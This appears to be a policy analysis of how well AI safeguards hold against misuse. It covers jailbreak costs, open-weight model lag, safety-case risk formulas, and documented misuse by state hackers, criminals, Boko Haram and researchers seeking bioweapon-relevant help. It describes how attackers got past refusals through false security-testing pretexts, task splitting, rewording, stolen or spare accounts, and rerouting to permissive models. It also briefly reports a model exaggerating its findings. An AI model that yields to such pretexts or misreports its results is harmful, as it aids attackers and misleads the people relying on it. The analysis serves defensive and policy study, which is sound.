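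Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and they trained only one model of each kind. The price also excludes the cost of finding the data, although most of the relevant sequences are public. Cheaper attacks may also exist. The AI company Scale and its academic partners found that harmful knowledge may survive in the inner layers of filtered models such as Evo 2, a DNA model, and that common techniques can recover it.

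Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Controlling the data looks promising because their models relied on sequences from a particular virus family to perform well on that family, so a group without those sequences would have trouble undoing the filtering. But this can only work for data that isn't already public.

Another approach is to confine hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and remove that part before release. The developer then gets two models from one training run and can offer the complete one only to trusted users.

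Blocking requests is harder in cybersecurity than in biology because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, and filtering training data is probably harder for the same reason. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before it published the model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three newer networks. The filtering clearly didn't make the model weak at hacking, though only a comparison with an unfiltered version could show whether it reduced the model's skill.

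### Testing the worst case before release

Since a developer can't recall an open-weight model, it makes sense to test what the model could do after someone retrains it. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking and, with web browsing, at biology. The fine-tuned versions were still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold in both subjects. They were at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

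This is a much better basis for a decision than testing whether the model refuses. A low score after serious retraining means that removing the safeguards wouldn't give an attacker much. But the score depends on how well the developer did the retraining, and an outsider with better methods or tools a year later might get more out of the same weights. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with what was already available, and that comparison becomes less reassuring if every company makes it. If ten companies each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase in danger could be large.

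A test like this would also be harder to pass now. OpenAI could point out that even a maliciously retrained gpt-oss was less capable than a closed model that, by OpenAI's own standard, had no hazardous capability. But Kimi K3.1 Pro performs like a closed model from June 2026, after companies had started treating their leading models as hazardous in both biology and cybersecurity.

### What defenders gain from open models

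Open-weight models have large benefits. AISI points out that people can run them without sending data to another company, adapt them to particular jobs, and rely on them not to change or disappear. The last benefit matters because customers can lose access to a hosted model, as they did with Fable 5 in June. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also needs direct access to a model's weights.

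Open-weight models can also help defenders. After the Hugging Face break-in, one helped the investigators when closed models refused to. Ng's letter treats this as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier, and it is a good one, because people responding to a break-in can't wait for a company to approve their account.

Still, one incident can't show whether defenders gain more than attackers. The investigators benefited from a model they could use without identifying themselves, and a criminal would benefit too. Vetted access to closed models could give many defenders the same help, often from a more capable model, without giving it to criminals. Small organisations and people in countries that the leading companies don't serve may never pass the vetting, so open models will probably remain most useful to them.

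AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. A software company might fix its own product in that time, but a hospital running old equipment may not be able to install the fixes before attackers have a model that can find the same flaws.

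## Comparing the cost of a jailbreak with what real attackers do

Whether the cost of a jailbreak stops an attacker depends on B, the most that attacker would spend. A $200 cost wouldn't stop an extortion gang. Needing weeks of expert work would stop most people acting alone, but probably not an intelligence service.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The table compares novices with organised groups, such as criminal gangs or terrorist organisations, and with states. Its entries are rough generalisations, except for the $30,000 figure.

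| | Lone novice | Organised group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Under $30,000 | Thousands to millions of dollars | More than any jailbreak is likely to cost |
| Skill | Little, in weapons or in jailbreaking | Uneven, but the group can train or recruit people | Can employ experts in both |
| Patience | Usually days or weeks | Months or years | Years |
| Fear of detection | High, since one police visit ends the plan | Lower, especially beyond the reach of police | Little fear of arrest, but a strong wish for secrecy |

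Skill separates these attackers more than money does. In principle, $30,000 would cover even two weeks of an expert's time, but a novice probably couldn't find a willing expert and might attract attention by looking for one.

Novices can get some of that skill free from other people. The German broadcaster DW cites an analysis by researchers Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, who watched supporters of Islamic State and of right-wing groups discuss AI in messaging channels. Some supporters shared prompts and links to conversations, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

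### State hackers and criminals

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

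None of this took much skill at jailbreaking. Most of the hackers' work probably went into software that ran many copies of Claude at once and tracked their progress, and even that relied mainly on free, publicly available hacking tools. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on it. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

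Anthropic eventually detected the hackers because of their sustained activity, and spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts. Monitoring shortened the campaign, but the group had already broken into a handful of its targets.

A year later, attackers with fewer resources were working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters ran Claude for about three weeks on an access key stolen from a victim, so they would have lost nothing of their own if it had been banned. In another break-in, they used a single stolen login token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

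Google's best-known case is harder to interpret. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to attack many organisations through a zero-day flaw that let them skip the second step of a login. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the code to exploit it, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.

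Google doesn't think the criminals used its model, Gemini, and doesn't know which model they used, so it can't tell whether they had to jailbreak anything or how long the work took. The model may have contributed substantially, because the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic that ordinary scanning tools tend to miss. Google discovered the exploit before the planned attack and told the software's maker, and this may have prevented the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them.

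The jailbreaks were simple in the cases where Google could see the prompts. A hacking group that Google calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert auditing a device. Google also saw attackers pool many accounts behind a single connection and register new accounts automatically, so each ban disrupts them less.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence on how terrorists use AI comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 people from the group's two factions. They described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosives.

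The models sometimes refused, but the former members considered this manageable. One commander said, "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions." Users reworded requests, asked outside trainers for help and switched accounts when one became risky.

No individual needed to be an expert, but the organisation put in considerable effort. Foreign jihadists brought laptops to the camps and taught selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak the models, in one case at a session for about 30 to 50 people. Both factions then set up specialist units that managed the accounts and answered questions from the ranks. Such a unit can keep a working jailbreak in use after the person who learned it has left.

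Former members said AI helped them make more powerful explosives and learn to attack in smaller, better coordinated groups. Juelich didn't measure how much the models improved the group's abilities, and doesn't claim that they enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members' memories of why a bomb worked better are weak evidence that AI improved it, but what they said about training, accounts and refusals seems more reliable, since they experienced these directly.

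The press accounts don't mention any detection by an AI company. The evidence came from interviews that Juelich could arrange only after almost a decade of work on the group. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to 2023–2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Either way, the training sessions happened between 2023 and 2025, so the study can't show whether the same methods would work against the best safeguards of late 2026.

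### Biological research through hidden accounts

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It didn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. They worked in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and reached it through resellers or American servers that hid their location.

In the first case, an Anthropic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and, when Claude refused a question, sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research documents.

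In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The researcher got past the regional block, but filters on the more capable models kept them on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks those two models gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and planning.

The other three projects met little resistance. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, and the filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. The filters let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region.

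Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's narrower reading seems better supported by what it published, since the same research could also help develop vaccines or medicines. But the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check either reading.

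In all of these cases, the attackers whose methods are known told false stories, divided up tasks, and used spare accounts and weaker models. None of the reports describes anyone spending weeks on a sophisticated jailbreak of a well-defended model. This may be because strong safeguards deter attackers. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one case of copying a model's outputs to train another. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of those nine months, and attackers with a simpler option had little reason to try it.

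### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

A developer that wants to release a model despite such attackers can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability from arguments that safeguards will stop people from using that ability. Clymer and colleagues work through an example of the second kind for a hypothetical model that could help novices cause large-scale harm.

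The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each person completes in a given time. Partly useful answers get partial credit. The red-teamers should be better at jailbreaking than most novices, have at least the same resources, and earn large rewards for success, so that the results don't overstate how strong the safeguards are.

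Constant bans would interrupt the test, so the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, it tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

The next step is to ask how many attackers would put up with the delay. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts a year, D the average damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) the chance of success after working for time t. The expected damage per year is:

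R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R once for a world without the model and once for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

Safeguards lower the risk by making each stage of a project take longer. If r is the number of requests answered, Q the number an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the time spent getting past safeguards for those r requests, then:

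p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

Suppose a project needs 100 answers and a novice would ask five questions a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If the red team's results suggest that jailbreaking would add 30 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 50 days. A novice who would give up after 40 days would stop before then.

A simpler version replaces the curves with four numbers:

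extra successes per year = attackers × share who persist × share who escape detection × added chance of success

If there are 100 attackers a year, 20% keep going long enough to find a working jailbreak, half of those avoid detection, and the model raises each remaining attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, then the model would cause about 0.1 extra successful attacks a year (100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01), or one every ten years. Whether that is acceptable depends on the damage. It might be tolerable if the attack meant a stolen database, but not if it meant a pandemic.

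Suppose someone posts a universal jailbreak that also evades most monitoring. If 90% of attackers persist and 90% of those escape detection, the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.81 a year, about eight times higher. That ratio doesn't depend on the number of attackers or the added chance of success, the two inputs nobody knows well. If each of those could be three times too high or too low, the original estimate could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.9. The method is therefore more reliable for estimating how much a change in safeguards matters than for estimating the absolute level of risk.

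The added chance of success also has to leave out any help the attacker could get from an open-weight model.

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It covers only novices and treats their attempts as independent. That assumption fits Boko Haram's units and the extremists' messaging channels poorly, because one person's discovery helps many others. The hypothetical developer tries to limit the damage from shared jailbreaks by testing after release and by buying jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice.

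Fast attacks are a further difficulty. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, but risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer that could respond within one month would have had time. Such a delay is plausible for a biological project that takes a novice months, but not for a break-in that takes three hours. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly, so it suits biological misuse much better than cyberattacks.

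### Whether materials, skill and intent are the real barriers

Sceptics think the cost of a jailbreak matters little because attackers have more trouble getting materials, laboratory skill and an organisation that can hold together, and because very few people want to kill thousands. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that a terrorist group with close ties to local people could lose recruits, money and legitimacy through indiscriminate killing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's influence on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

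Some of the documented cases support them. According to Anthropic, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and got enough past the safeguards by hiding its purpose and splitting up the work. The group then test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Software was only part of what it needed. Boko Haram's use of AI has also stayed conventional, although The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes Juelich as writing that some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

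The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) has published a reply to this argument, saying that people can want to cause mass harm without having the expertise to do it, and that models can supply some of that expertise by helping beginners work out what went wrong. This is reasonable in principle, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no detectable benefit on its main outcome, so for mid-2025 models the sceptics have the better evidence on novices.

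Lowering one barrier can matter even when the others remain high. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of getting the knowledge right, a 20% chance of obtaining the materials and a 5% chance of managing the laboratory work. The chance of doing all three is 0.1%. If a jailbroken model raises the first figure to 50%, the overall chance becomes 0.5%. The novice will still almost certainly fail, as the sceptic expects, but many such attempts would produce five times as many successes.

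The sceptical argument is weakest in biology when the attacker already has a laboratory. The scientists in Anthropic's cases were trained professionals, and the bird flu researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. A lack of materials or basic skill wouldn't have stopped them. Estimates of the risk from novices are of little use in judging the risk from people like this.

In cyber, the argument is much weaker, even for people with little skill. An attacker needs a computer and an internet connection, the hacking tools are free, and the model can do the work itself instead of teaching someone else to do it. Intent is also common, because stealing data is profitable. Some obstacles remain. The criminals in Google's case still needed valid passwords before they could use their exploit, and a well-run security team may catch an intruder. But a better model could help attackers overcome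 these obstacles, whereas no chatbot can supply the physical virus sample needed for a biological attack.

Attackers' intent still limits the worst cyberattacks. The attackers in these cases mostly wanted money or secrets, and an extortion gang gains nothing from causing deaths at a hospital. The evidence that cheap jailbreaks enable cybercrime is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they will lead to mass-casualty cyberattacks.

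### Why few known cases are weak evidence of safety

There is no public case of a jailbroken model helping someone carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. This is only limited reassurance, because such attacks would be rare even if models had made them considerably more likely. Suppose the annual chance of an attack was 1% before capable models and is now 5%. Three years without an attack would be 97% likely at the old rate and 86% likely at the new one, so seeing no attack in that time hardly distinguishes between them. It is better evidence that models haven't made such attacks common, since three years without one would be only 12.5% likely if the annual chance were 50%.

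The number of known attempts is also a poor guide to the total. A developer can look for misuse only on its own service, and it has agreed to keep no record of some customers' conversations. The platform in Anthropic's first biology case used such an arrangement. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model running on a private computer. Anthropic said in September that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of its platform's potential misuse for biological weapons, so the lack of earlier reports may partly reflect what companies chose to disclose.

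Detected cases probably underrepresent careful attackers, who are more likely to succeed than careless ones. Anthropic notes that a user who openly states a harmful aim is usually unsophisticated, while a capable user can make each request look like ordinary science.

There is already substantial public evidence that attackers use AI for less destructive violence. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks extremists' use of the internet, has documented more than 30 public cases in which AI gave operational help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. These cases don't establish that AI caused the deaths, since many of the attackers might have managed without it. The organisation also sent almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses to 27 leading models, one message at a time, and judged that about a third of the answers gave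 useful help beyond what is easy to find elsewhere. Violent extremists may therefore not need a jailbreak for much of what they ask today.

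## Estimating when a gap would matter

Three dates determine how long attackers have cheap access to a hazardous capability. The deployment date is when a developer first lets people use a model that has the capability. The hardening date is when jailbreaking the best-guarded models that have the capability starts to cost more than the likely attackers would spend. The open-weight date is when a developer publishes the weights of a model that has the capability.

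Attackers lack cheap access only between the hardening date and the open-weight date:

protected time = open-weight date − hardening date

A negative result means there is no protected time. Suppose safeguards take 12 months after deployment to become strong enough, and open-weight models trail closed ones by six months. An unguarded equivalent is then available six months before the safeguards are strong enough. Attackers can jailbreak the hosted model for the first six months and download the equivalent after that, so the developer's work never denies them this capability, though it may still be useful for the next model.

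| Months until safeguards are strong enough | Months until an open-weight equivalent | When attackers have cheap access | Protected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | Always | None |
| 3 | 6 | Months 0–3, then from month 6 | 3 months |
| 0 | 6 | From month 6 | 6 months |
| 12 | 18 | Months 0–12, then from month 18 | 6 months |

The last two rows have the same protected time, but in the last row attackers first get a year of cheap access. A weakly guarded hosted model with the same capability would also end the protected time, although its developer could fix the safeguards.

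The hardening date also depends on the attacker. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about five months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. If Fable 5's safeguards were too strong for low-skill attackers from the start, those attackers went without a comparable tool for at most about five months. AISI's experts jailbroke Fable 5 within days, so an equally skilled team may not have had to wait that long.

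### How long safeguards and open-weight copies take

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment. A developer can begin that work long before deploying a model, and a company that already has good biology filters can put them on its next model at launch. The 12-month wait in the example therefore applies to a company that starts late, or to a kind of misuse for which nobody has built good safeguards yet.

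Late starters may need less than a year, because FAR.AI also found that every weakness its tests exposed belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. Anthropic took less than three weeks in June to train a filter against the technique Amazon's researchers had reported. But that filter covered only that technique, and a company copying a rival's published methods would still have to tune them to its own model and users.

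Estimates of the open-weight lag run from about two to seven months, depending on what they measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index of ability and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release, while the leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its own. Epoch AI puts the average general lag since January 2026 at four months. For cyber ability, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a longer lag than AISI's latest estimate of about four months, partly because it used an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

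All of these lags start from the public release of a closed model. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer can start preparing safeguards as soon as it sees the capability in its own laboratory, so it may have more time than the lag suggests.

With a lag of two to seven months, a developer that starts working on safeguards only at deployment will probably finish too late. Most of the protected time has to come from work done before deployment.

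### Why a forty-fold rise is not a trend

AISI found that the time needed to break safeguards rose forty-fold over six months, a much faster pace that does not seem to have lasted. Forty-fold is about 5.3 doublings, or one roughly every 34 days. Another year at that rate would have raised the time from seven hours to 11,200 hours, more than five years of full-time work, but the best-defended models of 2026 take experts weeks to break.

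Two measurements can't distinguish steady growth from a single jump. If a company adds its first good output filter between two releases, the second model may be far harder to break, but that gain happens only once. AISI didn't name the two models, so some of the difference could also be because they came from different companies.

The rate also depends heavily on the earlier result. AISI's team broke the earlier model in ten minutes because a suitable attack was already public. If nobody had posted that attack and the team had needed an hour, the later model would have taken seven times as long instead of forty, and the doubling time would have been 65 days.

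Both measurements concern biological misuse, which AISI calls one of the most heavily defended domains, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for cyber misuse. AISI also cautions that its test measures whether a model complies, not whether the answer is accurate or a novice could use it.

The hardening date depends heavily on how quickly the cost of breaking a model doubles. Suppose breaking a model costs $8,000 today and the likely attacker would spend up to $30,000. The cost has to double about 1.9 times to exceed that budget. This would take two months if the cost doubled every 34 days, but almost a year if it doubled every six months. For an attacker with $1 million, it would take eight months at the faster rate and three and a half years at the slower one. The attacker's budget may also grow in the meantime.

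The 34 days can't be compared directly with a doubling time for capability, because the first is based on hours of work by a jailbreaker and the second is usually based on the length of task a model can complete. Safeguards that started out very weak could also remain too weak even if the time needed to break them doubled every month.

### Whether capability is speeding up

Developers already treat their leading models as hazardous in biology and cybersecurity, so forecasts now matter mainly for the next level of danger. In biology, that level is Anthropic's CB-2, which a model would reach if it could stand in for scarce weapons experts.

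The most direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. After spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

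Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Public data also give a weaker signal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looks only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

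Faster AI progress makes a fixed delay in building safeguards riskier. Suppose closed models used to gain a new dangerous skill every eight months and now gain one every four. During a year spent building safeguards, they would gain three skills instead of one or two. AI could speed up work on safeguards too, but testing them against human attackers takes weeks or months and may be harder to shorten.

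METR's result is probably more informative about cyber than about biology. Much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and code that attacks a computer either works or doesn't. Biological work gives slower and less certain feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every four months on METR's original tests, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

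The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, took METR's estimate as a reason to expect much more capable models soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

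An AI that could do that would presumably meet CB-2. In early December 2026, the end of 2027 was about 13 months away, and FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards took a year to build. A company that lacks safeguards for some kind of expert-level misuse would therefore have to start building them almost at once to be ready for the fast scenario.

This group's forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. But in August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up that they inferred from METR's report three months later.

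Several people expect slower progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and doesn't show that AI that can do this research could quickly learn everything else. Tadepalli also thinks a good part of Anthropic's acceleration comes from having more computing power for experiments. OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or staff they would give up to keep their latest models. Tadepalli calculates from their answers that AI makes them work about 1.3 times as fast, whereas Anthropic's informal staff polls had reached 12 times.

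*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart gave task lengths 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI research to be fully automated sooner than before, but still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will limit what follows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

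These objections seem strong enough to make it doubtful that AI will beat experts at everything by 2027. They are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker doesn't need a superhuman AI researcher to break into a hospital's systems, and AISI has already seen models complete its hardest network.

### What forecasters expected of pandemic risk

A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) shows how quickly an AI capability can arrive. FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's baseline as 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

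Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it when FRI and SecureBio tested it in April 2025. A safeguards plan based on those forecasts would have set its deadline at least five years too late.

The result doesn't mean that the real risk rose to 1.5% that month. Someone told to imagine that AI had passed this test by early 2026 would probably also imagine faster progress in other dangerous skills. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial also found no detectable benefit from mid-2025 models on its central tasks. The experts were better placed to judge which abilities would be worrying than how much one exam score would add to a very small probability.

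FRI also asked what would happen if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25%, slightly below the figure for the virology exam, although this scenario sounds much more dangerous. The particular virus may explain the difference, or the estimates may just be rough.

In the influenza scenario, safeguards reduced the estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the added risk. The lower estimate assumes that companies protect their models against jailbreaks and keep the weights of leading models closed, and that major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Open-weight models now trail leading closed models by months, so the whole reduction shouldn't be attributed to jailbreak protection alone.

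### Withholding a model or delaying its launch

A developer can postpone the deployment date by withholding a model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The Star reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement. Security teams therefore had a public warning while the model was still withheld.

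Competing models limited how much time defenders gained from Anthropic withholding Mythos Preview. AISI saw a similarly large jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same month, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro just under seven months after Anthropic's announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the later Mythos 5, which suggests it is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. If so, withholding Mythos Preview could have given defenders at most seven months before anyone could download an equivalent.

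A withheld model can also leak. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the model's weights. If companies keep their best models private, outsiders will also find it harder to tell how soon the next dangerous capability will reach the public.

Delaying a launch until safeguards are ready is a more limited form of withholding. FAR.AI says an unnamed leading developer recently delayed a launch to add stronger biological and cyber safeguards. A long enough delay prevents the period of easy access that attackers would otherwise have after the launch.

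A developer that delays a launch to finish its safeguards loses sales, and the delay doesn't necessarily postpone the release of an equivalent open-weight model. Suppose a company could launch in January but needs 12 months for safeguards, while an open-weight developer, working independently, will publish an equivalent model in July. If the company waits the full year, its guarded model will launch six months after the unguarded one. Waiting is much more useful if the safeguards need only another month or two, and the company is also more likely to resist the pressure to launch early.

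### Limiting access to vetted users

Vetted access lets some people use a capability before it is safe to offer to everyone. It is especially valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. A model that would endanger a network in June may be less of a threat in December if the network's owner has spent those six months using the model to make repairs.

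More users mean more accounts to steal. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in any month. With 50 accounts, the chance that an attacker gets into at least one over six months is 26% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). With 1,000 accounts, it is 99.8%. These figures are invented and treat thefts as independent, but such thefts do happen. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used a victim's stolen access key to run Claude for about three weeks.

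A stolen account is much less dangerous than a copy of the weights, because the developer can monitor the account and close it. But a short attack may finish before anyone notices, and a bad actor with real credentials may pass the vetting. Very small programmes reduce these risks but leave out many people who need help, such as the staff of a small hospital.

### Defences outside the model

Better safeguards delay an attacker's access to a capability, while outside defences reduce the harm it can do once the attacker has it. Outside defences are therefore the main protection left after the open-weight date.

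Patching software removes flaws that attackers would exploit, but a published fix can also show them which part of the program was broken. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. They started from security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped. An attack needed only one click from the victim.

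Suppose users receive a fix two weeks after developers publish it, and an attacker with a model needs two days to write an exploit. Every user is exposed for 12 days, and anyone who delays installing the update is exposed for longer. If the attacker needed three weeks, users who updated promptly would be safe. As models get faster at writing exploits, software makers will have to ship fixes almost as soon as they publish them, or hide the details until the update is out.

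Many organisations can't install updates that quickly. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. In the same article, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. That is a good reason to build shared defences, but they help only the organisations that have adopted them.

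Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders by checking whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A novice with a downloaded model and no laboratory contacts might get good instructions but still fail to obtain the material.

Screening only works well if suppliers everywhere do it, which is why FRI asked about a legal requirement in the major economies. It would also do less against trained scientists. A researcher at a recognised institute might pass the customer check. One who already has samples of a virus may not need to order its DNA, and the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's cases probably had them. Against such attackers, society would have to rely more on detecting outbreaks early and producing vaccines quickly, both of which take years to prepare for.

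Governments may not notice the need for outside defences in time. The White House's new voluntary scheme for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but reportedly not open-weight ones, for which outside defences matter most. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that she was kept up at night by how fast the technology was moving relative to governments.

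### Temporary and lasting gaps

A gap on a hosted model is temporary if the developer can close it and no equally capable model is cheaply available elsewhere. It becomes lasting when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

The longer a gap lasts, the more risk it adds. FRI's median expert estimated that AI matching the best virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the annual chance of a large epidemic. At that rate, a six-month gap would add very roughly 0.6 percentage points to the chance of such an epidemic, and a ten-year gap would add about 11. The six-month figure may be too low, because someone who gets the crucial answers during the gap can keep them and act years later.

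A temporary gap in cybersecurity can lead to serious damage, since attackers can break into a company in hours and a universal jailbreak can spread in a day. But a lasting gap may become less dangerous as people fix the flaws that a given model can find. Today's open-weight models would be less useful to criminals in 2030 if most of those flaws had been fixed by then, though old equipment that nobody updates would stay vulnerable.

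A series of temporary gaps can be as bad as a lasting one. If a developer adds a new hazardous capability every six months and needs six months to protect each one, its newest capability will always be exposed, even though it eventually closes every gap.
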